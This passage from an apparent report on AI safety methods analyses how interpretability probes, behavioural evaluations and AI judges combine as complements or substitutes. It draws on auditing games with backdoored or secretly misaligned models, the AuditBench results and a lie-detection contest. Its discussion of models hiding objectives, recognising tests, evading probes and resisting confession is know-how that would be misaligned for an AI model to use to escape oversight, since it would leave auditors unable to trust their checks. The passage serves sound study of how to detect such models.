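| 5% | Release | 0.130 | 0.027 | Substitutes |
| 20% | Hold | 0 | 0.198 | Complements |

At 5%, a single failure is enough to make the company hold the model, so either test can largely replace the other. At 1%, a failure is more likely to be a false alarm, so the company holds the model only after two failures. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%,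 but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%, which is much more likely to justify treatment.

Two tests can be complements even when one pass is enough to change the decision from hold to release. This happens when both tests have miss rates of 0.3 and there is a 20% chance that the model is unsafe. Shah and colleagues give a similar example with three possible states and three actions, one of them a safe option. At one set of beliefs, each source could move the decision-maker from the safe option to a different one of the other two actions, and seeing one source made the other 2.25 times as valuable. At another set of beliefs, both sources informed the choice between the same two actions, and the value of either source fell from 2.5 to about 0.09 once the other was known. They suggest that sources which inform different choices tend to be complements, but leave the precise rule as an open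 question.

If the company can only release the model or hold it back, it uses both tests to make the same choice. If it can also retrain the model, it has another choice to make, and interpretability can inform that choice once the scenarios have found a fault. The two methods may then be complements even if both are strong, just as they were complements when a repair needed both.

There are two reasons for some caution about the preprint. Shah and colleagues checked their proofs by computer in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, but the checked versions assume the algebraic conditions that the preprint derives by hand from its geometry. The preprint's closing remark that source A may be a substitute for source B while B is a complement to A also conflicts with the formula in its appendix, which gives the same interaction whichever source comes first.

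The results also depend on the company having only a few options. If it could release the model with any amount of monitoring, almost every test result would slightly change the amount it chose. The flat stretch of the graph would disappear, and few informative tests would be worthless on their own.

### When both tests miss the same models

Independent errors were a generous assumption. Two tests may miss the same unsafe models, for example because both depend on the same idea of what a backdoor looks like. Let j be the joint miss rate, the share of unsafe models that both tests pass, and suppose that false alarms on safe models are still independent. If the company releases only after two passes, the value of both tests is

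0.648 − 1.8j.

If each test has a miss rate of 0.3 and the misses are independent, then j = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the pair is worth 0.486. Each test alone is worth 0.18, so the break-even point is j = 0.16, where the pair is worth 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36. At j = 0.2 the pair is worth 0.288, so the second test adds 0.108, less than the 0.18 it is worth alone. The tests have become substitutes, although neither has become less accurate.

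If the two tests are independent, the second misses 30% of the unsafe models that got past the first. It misses 53% at the break-even point and 67% at j = 0.2. At j = 0.26 it misses 87% and adds nothing, because the few extra unsafe models it catches only make up for the safe ones it holds back.

The break-even point depends on how strong the tests are. As long as a single test can justify a release, it is j = 2m − 0.44. This is zero when m = 0.22, so two tests that each miss less than 22% of unsafe models are substitutes here even if they never miss the same model. This is partly because even a perfect test would be worth only 0.8, the payoff from releasing every safe model and no unsafe ones, so two tests worth 0.63 each can't be worth 1.26 together. When m is 0.4 or more, each test is worth nothing alone, so by the argument above the tests can't be substitutes however much their errors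 overlap. Overlap therefore determines whether tests are complements or substitutes only when their miss rates are between 22% and 40%.

Overlap still changes how much the second test adds when the tests are stronger or weaker. With miss rates of 0.5, the value of the pair falls from 0.198 under independence to zero when j reaches 0.36.

### What the example takes for granted

These calculations assume that the company knows its tests' error rates, including the joint miss rate. Suppose each test misses half of the unsafe models and the company believes the errors are independent, which would make j = 0.25. It releases the model after two passes and expects to gain 0.198. If j is really 0.4, the policy's expected payoff is 0.648 − 0.72 = −0.072, and the company would have done better to hold every model without testing. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They find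 that when people treat an AI system's advice as independent of what they already know, informative advice can make their decisions worse. In their account, the benefit of a new signal is its marginal value to someone who uses it perfectly, minus a penalty for using it badly, so the rule that more information never hurts applies only when that penalty is zero.

The example fixes the payoffs too. If an unsafe release caused a loss of 4 instead of 9, a single test with a miss rate of 0.5 would be worth 0.32 and the second would add only 0.128, so the weak tests that were complements would become substitutes. Two people who agree on every error rate can still disagree about whether the methods are complements if they disagree about how bad an unsafe release would be. The example also treats all unsafe releases as equally harmful. If the models that both tests miss tend to be the most dangerous,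 the joint miss rate understates the effect of the overlap.

The example also assumes that the model does not adapt to the tests. Suppose the company measured a 30% miss rate for its scenarios on earlier models, but an unsafe new model can recognise the scenarios and passes them 90% of the time, as often as a safe one would. The probe still misses 30% of unsafe models. If the company still requires both passes, the value of the pair is 0.162 instead of the 0.486 it expects. The probe alone would be worth more, at 0.18, because the scenarios now hold back safe and unsafe models at the same rate.

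## Whether the methods fail in the same conditions

The joint miss rate in the release example was an assumption. A real company would have to find out whether the unsafe models that pass its scenarios also get past its probe and its critics. Engineers who build aircraft controls and nuclear safety systems have faced the same problem for decades, and some have measured how often separate safeguards fail together.

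### How correlation limits defence in depth

People often explain defence in depth with the Swiss cheese model, associated with the psychologist James Reason. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate how likely ten safeguards are to fail together if each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the probability is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.1, the same as with a single safeguard.

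Even a rare shared cause of failure can remove most of the benefit of combining safeguards. Suppose a condition that occurs 1% of the time defeats all ten safeguards, and their failures are otherwise independent. If each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, the chance that all ten fail is about 1%, which is a hundred million times higher than if all their failures were independent. A single safeguard that failed 1% of the time would work just as well. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would make almost no difference, so the company would do better to look for one that works in the shared condition.

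### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai try to identify failure conditions that AI safety techniques share. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and they rate seven techniques against seven failure modes.

Debate, weak-to-strong generalisation and iterated amplification appeared earlier. Two other techniques train a model on ratings of its outputs, one using ratings from people and the other using ratings from an AI system. Representation engineering is an interpretability technique that finds patterns in a model's activations for concepts such as honesty, then changes those patterns to steer the model. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.

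In the table, "yes" means Dung and Mai think the condition could make the technique fail, and a question mark means they consider it unclear.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the cost of safety | No | No | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
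| Capability is extreme or rises suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Deceptive alignment appears early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dangerous generalisation from alignment training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

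A deceptively aligned model pretends to share its developers' aims. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Dangerous generalisation occurs when a model behaves well in training but differently in new situations.

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical ratings, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. According to the table, a company that used all three would still be exposed to five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, which they say would prevent almost all the failure modes if the two are compatible.

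The ratings do support that claim, but representation engineering avoids five of the seven conditions by itself, and debate avoids only one more, deceptive alignment. The seventh, dangerous generalisation, can defeat both. Dung and Mai imply in their discussion that representation engineering avoids this problem, but they rate it as vulnerable. Elsewhere they call dangerous generalisation a key failure mode, because training with the technique might teach a model to deceive more effectively.

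The evidence that debate can deal with deceptive alignment is also limited. Dung and Mai rely on formal results in which honest strategies succeed, and they acknowledge that whether debate works in practice is an open question. The conditions may also occur together, since a model that hides its aims from its developers might also collude with its opponent in a debate. Both techniques could then fail, representation engineering because of the deception and debate because of the collusion, even though the table shows that one of them still works under each condition alone.

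Some of Dung and Mai's ratings don't match their reasons. They rate iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but write that the AI systems working on its subtasks may be prone to both. They mark the effect of extreme capability on Scientist AI as unclear, but call extreme capability a failure mode in the text. They describe their analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain. The ratings are their own judgements and don't estimate how likely each condition is or how often a technique would fail in it, so counting shared failure conditions doesn't give a joint miss rate.

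Dung and Mai also left out safety evaluations, because they compared only ways of making a model safe through training and design. Their paper therefore covers interpretability and scalable oversight but can't show how all three families of methods overlap. A column for behavioural evaluation in their table would probably have a "yes" for deceptive alignment, since a deceptively aligned model would behave well in tests. Evaluation would then share that weakness with representation engineering.

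### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence directly. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side and vote on each output, so the others should outvote a mistake in one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

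In the best-known test of the idea, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the resulting 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared them with a well-tested reference program.

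The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two inputs eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 joint failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

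Some pairs overlapped far more than this average. One program from Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them. The Californian program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so being taught at the same university doesn't explain them.

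About half of the 45 faults the researchers found appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. These mistakes came from misunderstanding the mathematics, not from the specification. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove the faults unique to one program and leave the shared ones. AI safety methods could keep their shared faults in the same way if researchers improve each method by testing it on flaws they already recognise.

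The experiment covered one application and fairly small programs, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but that the improvement may be smaller than if the versions failed independently.

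### Why difficult cases produce joint failures

Programs written by people who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) helps explain why. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the model's key idea is that some inputs are more difficult than others, so any program is more likely to fail on them.

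Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Across all inputs, one program fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. If two programs have separate authors, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so their joint failure rate is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the rate at which both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so otherwise the programs fail together more often than that. The same applies to two safety tests of the same kind, with unsafe models in place of inputs.

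Different kinds of tests may find different models difficult. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties for tests A and B, the joint miss rate is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, in which case the two tests together miss fewer unsafe models than they would if they were independent. Suppose the company's unsafe models fall into two equally large groups. In every row of the next table, the scenarios and the probe each miss 30% of unsafe models overall. The last column uses the release example, where two tests with these miss rates become substitutes when their joint miss rate exceeds 16%.

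| Scenarios' miss rate in each group | Probe's miss rate in each group | Joint miss rate | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% | 9% | Complements |
| 10% and 50% | 10% and 50% | 13% | Complements |
| 0% and 60% | 0% and 60% | 18% | Substitutes |
| 10% and 50% | 50% and 10% | 5% | Complements |

The best reason to expect more from combining interpretability with evaluation than from adding a second set of scenarios is that the two methods may fail in different conditions. A backdoor with a rare trigger is hard to find with any set of scenarios, because the trigger is unlikely to appear in them. If the model's internals contain some sign of the backdoor even without the trigger, a probe may find the backdoor more easily. If there is no such sign, the backdoor is hard to find with either method, even though the two work differently.

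### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers also combine different kinds of evidence that a system is safe. A UK defence standard, for example, suggested supporting a safety claim with two separate arguments, one based on logical proof and one on statistical testing. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models this kind of two-part argument for the claim that a system fails on no more than one in 1,000 demands.

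In the testing leg, engineers run the software on thousands of inputs and see no failures, but this evidence depends on the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. In the verification leg, engineers check that the software meets its specification, which is little help if the specification is wrong. Someone who doubts the specification will probably doubt the oracle too. The model cautiously assumes that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes verification against a wrong specification.

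The link between these doubts can matter a great deal. In one calculation, an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. Success in both legs leaves a 0.022% doubt about the safety claim if the oracle is certain to be right when the specification is wrong, but a 9.8% doubt, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is certain to be wrong too.

With less extreme assumptions, Littlewood and Wright found that each leg of the argument alone left a doubt of 12%, and both together left 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts as if the legs were independent would give 1.4%. The second leg is still useful, but an expert who ignored what the legs had in common would be overconfident.

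A second success can even lower confidence. In another example, the expert starts with 80% confidence in the claim. Successful verification alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 99.96%. If the expert learns of the successful verification after seeing the test results, confidence falls to 96.7%.

Successful verification makes the expert suspect the specification. Very few systems in the example are perfect, so a system would pass verification less than 1% of the time if the specification were correct, but always if it were wrong. The specification and the oracle also tend to be wrong together, so the expert loses some trust in the tests. The chance that both are wrong rises from 0.04% after successful testing to 3.7% after testing and verification both succeed.

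This is consistent with the rule that more information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it properly. The rule applies to the average over all possible results, so one apparently good result can still reveal a problem. The example may be unrealistic. The expert starts more than 99.9% sure that the specification is correct, and Littlewood and Wright say that some of their values seem unlikely for real experts. They also looked for the reverse case, in which successful testing lowers confidence after successful verification, but couldn't find one.

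In the running example, the company's idea of what concealment looks like is similar to the specification. The company may use it both to choose training examples for the probe and to write instructions for the model that grades the scenarios. If the probe detects no concealment in a type of model it usually flags, the researchers should check whether the probe's labels are wrong and whether the same mistake has affected the grades.

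### Correlated errors between AI models

AI models can carry out many of the tasks in interpretability, evaluation and scalable oversight, so a gap in one model family's knowledge could affect the results of all three. Using different models may help, but only if they make different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading because accurate models agree often even if their errors are independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The researchers therefore calculated

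similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what independent models with the same accuracy would show. Their measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer, and it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and a positive score means that they agree more often.

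The researchers asked nine models to judge, without seeing the correct answers, how 39 models had answered 8,707 difficult questions in 14 subjects. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

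Differences between models also helped in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on weaker models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The strong models' accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. For every pair, the gain was larger on tasks where the two models were less similar, which suggests that a supervisor adds more when it knows different things from its student.

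Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If this continues, replacing one capable judge with another will do less to reduce shared errors. But the judges in the study were small or medium-sized models from 2024, and similarity tended to have less effect on the larger judges' scores. The judging experiment also used exam questions. Models that make the same mistakes in chemistry may not overlook the same backdoors, so safety researchers would need to measure that separately.

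Adding more judges can make a majority vote less accurate on cases that most judges get wrong. Suppose a case is so difficult that a randomly chosen judge gets it wrong 60% of the time. If the errors are otherwise independent, a majority of three judges gets it wrong 65% of the time.

### What the three methods can share

If the teams use the same AI assistant, their methods can fail together even if they never exchange results. Suppose the assistant doesn't recognise a certain kind of backdoor. It won't write a scenario to look for that backdoor or mention it when criticising code, and it may label the corresponding feature as something harmless.

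The methods may also depend on the same inputs. If the company runs its probe only on activations from the test scenarios, and none of them contains the trigger for a backdoor, the backdoor may not show up in either the model's behaviour or its activations. A critic that sees only the code written in those scenarios has the same problem. The interpretability team could collect activations from other inputs or study the model's weights directly. This would take more work than reusing the scenarios, but it would make the probe's errors less dependent on the choice of tests.

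A shared assumption about what misalignment looks like is harder to notice. If everyone at the company expects a misaligned model to lie, they will write scenarios about lying, train the probe on lies and tell the critics to look for false statements. A model that misleads customers by leaving out true information could pass all three checks, and the agreement between them would make the company more confident than it should be.

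### Measuring the joint miss rate

To measure how much the methods' errors overlap, researchers need models they know are unsafe, which they can create by planting flaws, as in auditing games. They should apply each method without seeing the others' results and record which models it misses. Knowing only each method's miss rate is not enough, because if two methods each miss 30% of unsafe models, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 30%. Researchers also need safe models to measure false alarms. When a company requires a model to pass both tests, overlap in false alarms means it holds back fewer safe models. If both tests wrongly flag the same 10% of safe models, the company holds back 10% of them, compared with 19% if the false alarms were independent.

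Suppose researchers test the scenarios and the probe on 150 unsafe models, and each method misses 45 of them. If the misses are independent, the two methods will miss about 14 of the same models. At the break-even point in the release example, they will miss 24 of the same models. A sample of this size would distinguish these two cases about four times in five at the 5% significance level. The models should come from different training runs and have different kinds of flaws, because 150 copies of one model with similar flaws would provide much less information.

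Testing whether two methods fail independently takes far larger experiments when the methods are stronger. If each misses 5% of unsafe models and their misses are independent, both will miss the same model 0.25% of the time, so researchers would need 4,000 unsafe models to expect ten joint misses. The problem is more extreme for software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for such software.

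The choice of flaws can also bias the result. If the same people build the tests and plant the flaws, they will probably plant the kinds they know how to look for, and the joint miss rate will look too low. Outsiders should therefore design at least some of the flaws, without telling the test builders what kinds to expect.

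## What access to internals adds to an audit

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues for looking inside models. He accepts that people can learn something by talking to a model. But he writes that "external behavior is not reliable" for detecting deceit, and he compares questioning a model to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants interpretability to become a kind of brain scan with a high chance of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, and he would bet on this happening within five to ten years.

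Amodei says in a footnote that he doesn't regard interpretability as the only tool for reducing risk. Some readers have taken him to make the stronger claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, because a model can fake its behaviour much more easily than its internal computations.

The main objection is that interpretability has serious problems of its own. Sparse autoencoders separate a network's features imperfectly, so researchers miss some and misread others. If they find no deceptive mechanism, they can't tell whether the model has none or they overlooked it. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways their tools can't read. On this view, interpretability is worth using as one method among several, because its errors may be less correlated with those of behavioural tests. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000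 Hours that developers need a portfolio of methods. He also said he had come round to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. His team has since moved towards work it can test on current models, as Nanda (2025) describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Even if both families of methods are unreliable, an auditor must decide whether to use one or both. The choice depends on how many more flaws the auditor would find with access to a model's internals than with the best tests that don't need it. Researchers have begun to measure this by planting flaws in models and testing which tools help find them.

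### Four human teams and an AI auditor

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues proposed auditing games to check whether audits work. They gave a model a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and trained it not to admit this. Human teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Amodei writes that some teams used interpretability tools productively in the exercise.

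This result shows that interpretability can contribute to a successful audit, but not how much it adds. A team that found the objective with a sparse autoencoder might have found it a little later by asking the model the right question. To measure the difference, researchers would need to compare many similar teams with and without the tools. Expert auditors are scarce, and each can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

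Researchers can rerun an AI auditor from the same starting point as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that played the same game by talking to the model, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They concluded that interpretability and the training-data search were both key to winning. However, they had used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate may not carry over to other models.

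In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent's interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed this with a behavioural test, raising the subject in conversation. Each method made the other more valuable, as in the earlier example where a repair needed both. But an auditor can find hypotheses in other ways, such as by searching the training data, so interpretability may be a complement to ordinary questioning and a substitute for other sources of hypotheses.

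### Thirteen sets of tools and 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues compared many of these sources in AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, and planted each one in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Two copies learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and two from sample conversations demonstrating it. The researchers also trained every copy not to confess, using one of two methods. The simpler method showed the model good answers to probing questions, and the more robust one also showed it confessions to avoid.

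The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. By default, the agent could only chat with the model and set its standing instructions. The researchers then added one tool at a time.

Three of the black-box tools change how the auditor gets text from the model. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues a passage with no chat format. Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which a second AI model writes many varied inputs and gives the auditor all the results.

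| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens shows which words rank as most likely partway through a model's computation, and activation oracles are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The researchers also tried two kinds of steering, in which they added a pattern to the model's activations to make it more honest or more willing to confess.

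The white-box tools helped with only one group of models, those that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the simpler training against confession. On these models, agents with a white-box tool succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 40.2% for the default agent. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same simpler training. On models with the more robust training, the tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 percentage points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 for those that had learned from conversations.

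These changes average about zero across the four equally large groups, but the tools differed widely. Honesty steering did badly enough to cancel out the gains from the other four white-box tools, which averaged about three percentage points above the default. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little overall.

The white-box tools also helped most on the models where the best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, already worked well. Investigations using scaffolded text completion found the planted behaviour 86.6% of the time on those models. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models that had learned from conversations. There was more room for improvement on the latter models, but the average white-box tool added almost nothing or made results worse.

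One behaviour shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The models were sceptical about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one of them, the default agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations. With a sparse autoencoder it found it in 8, because active features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it found it in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion.

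The sparse autoencoder raised the success rate from 6% with ordinary chat to 50%. Scaffolded prefilling succeeds 94% of the time. If an auditor who already has it also runs a separate investigation with the sparse autoencoder, the combined rate is 97%, assuming that the two succeed independently and that either one is enough. The gain from the sparse autoencoder depends mainly on the strength of the black-box tool, since it is 44 percentage points over ordinary chat but only 3 when added to scaffolded prefilling. The methods are substitutes here because both supply leads and the auditor needs only one good lead.

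None of the white-box tools helped with another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 investigations of another. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how it treated people from different companies.

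An outside auditor needs more than a chat window to get these results. The scaffolded tools count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but the auditor has to be able to write part of the model's reply or remove the chat format, which ordinary customers may not be able to do. Some of the benefit that people hope to get from access to a model's internals may come from giving auditors more ways to put text into the model.

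### Why useful evidence can fail to help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence about a behaviour without improving the agent's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent often made poor use of its tools. In two-thirds of the investigations where it had unscaffolded text completion, it never used the tool. When it had prefilling, it often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding helped because the agent no longer had to come up with good inputs itself.

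Some tools also distracted the agent. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Summaries of long conversations between the model and Petri, an automated tester, had a similar effect. With them, the agent found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in only 37 of 64 investigations, down from 60, though it found another, giving in to users who are wrong, in 41, up from 17. It also asked the model about a third as many questions of its own.

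The theory of information value assumes a decision-maker can ignore a result that doesn't help. This agent couldn't, and the resulting loss is an example of the penalty Amin and colleagues subtract when people use a new signal badly. A company could avoid some of the loss by running one agent with the summaries and another without them, then pooling the results. The marginal value of the summaries would then be positive for both behaviours, although the company would pay for two investigations.

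The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to write programs that simply returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found a relevant feature, for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and code. It found checking a hypothesis easier than thinking of one. A more capable auditor might therefore get more from the same internal readings, and the low marginal value of white-box tools in AuditBench may partly reflect the ability of Claude Haiku 4.5. But a more capable auditor might also think of better questions without these tools.

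### Finding out what a model knows

Auditors sometimes need to find a fact that a model has learned but won't reveal. Interpretability seems well suited to this because the model has to represent the fact somewhere to use it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to keep secrets. One gave hints about a secret word without saying it, another followed coded instructions without revealing their meaning, and the third gave advice that assumed a particular gender for the user while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller AI model then tried to guess each secret.

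In one set of tests, a smaller model tried to identify a secret that another model had been trained to keep. It read either an ordinary exchange alone or the exchange plus information from the secret-keeper's activations. The added information raised its success rate in most settings, so by this measure access to internals was clearly useful. The same kind of information from the original model, before the training that created the secret, gave little or no help. The benefit therefore came mostly from what the model had learned in that training.

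The researchers also tested questions that tried to make the model reveal its secret, and prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender. In those two settings, white-box tools did better than simply reading the exchange but worse than the black-box tools. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret. Its activations may then not contain the secret at that moment, in which case a tool that reads them will find nothing.

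The choice of inputs therefore matters for both interpretability and behavioural testing. An ordinary request for advice may make the model use information it has about the user, which interpretability methods can then detect. An auditor who reads activations only from refusals will probably miss it. Better behavioural tests can make interpretability more useful by putting the model in situations where it uses the information the auditor is looking for.

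The secret word was harder to find. All the methods, including prefilling, were largely ineffective with direct questions. Success improved notably when the researchers combined prefilling-based attacks with a request to say the word in another language, or with fuzzing, which adds random noise to the model's activations. Fuzzing alone was largely ineffective, so this is some evidence that access to internals can make a behavioural technique more valuable even when the internal method doesn't work well by itself. Much of the AuditBench evidence suggests the opposite, but the black-box tools there were already strong.

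### Detecting lies with and without internals

Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest run by Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, came closer to measuring what access to internals adds to strong black-box methods. In it, 19 teams competed to detect lies by AI models. EleutherAI, which led for most of the contest, has published an account of it. Black-box detectors could read a conversation, question the suspect model and consult a smaller trusted model. White-box detectors could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities.

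The organisers based the final ranking on AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

In EleutherAI's black-box method, the trusted model first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims and judged whether the reply was deceptive, doing so twice with the options in a different order because order can affect the answer. The method reached a mean AUROC of 0.926 across three model families and two sets of conversations. Adding signals from the suspect model's internals raised the mean to 0.945. On the last day, a rival team overtook both entries, scoring roughly 0.95 without internals and 0.97 with them, again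 a gap of about 0.02.

The added signals raised the score by 0.019 out of a possible 0.074, removing about a quarter of the black-box method's errors in ranking lies above honest replies. The score rose by between 0.011 and 0.060 in five of the six combinations of model family and conversations, and fell by 0.018 in the other. All these scores come from validation data that the teams could submit to repeatedly, so they may be too high, and the gap between the black-box and white-box entries could be different on new data.

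It is also unclear how much of the gain came from interpretability. For every conversation, EleutherAI showed the suspect model its own exchange in a new context, asked whether its last reply had been accurate and honest, and read the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This is closer to questioning the model than to examining its internal workings, although the contest treated it as white-box. A developer could give auditors these probabilities without the activations. EleutherAI used a probe on the activations only when the suspect model had used tools and the trusted model found no factual claims to check.

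Its researchers were cautious about probes because they had seen them fail on new kinds of lies. After the contest, they ran five probes on a wider range of datasets. Each did well on some datasets but gave lies lower scores than honest replies on at least one. The organisers' own probes had also done poorly, with mean AUROCs of 0.565 to 0.644, compared with 0.758 for a simple black-box judge. A company that compared only these figures might abandon white-box methods, even though the best entries improved when they added signals from the suspect model.

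How well black-box detectors worked depended partly on the kind of lie. Most lies in the contest were about facts that the trusted model could also recall. EleutherAI tested how much this shared knowledge could help detection by giving judges 120 trivia questions, each with the same reply from a model saying it didn't know the answer. In earlier tests, the model had reliably answered half of the questions correctly. Although the replies were identical, three judges distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have used their own ability to answer a question to estimate whether the other model could. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B, the trusted model in the contest, could answer a question predicted the lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

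Similarity between models helped the judge in this test guess what the suspect knew, whereas Goel and colleagues found that it led judges to share other models' mistakes. But the guess would be much worse if the suspect knew something the judge didn't, as an advanced model often would. The judge would also struggle if the suspect misled people by leaving things out instead of making false claims. Internals could add more in those cases, but the contest mostly covered cases where a judge could check the facts.

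### When an auditor also has to clear safe models

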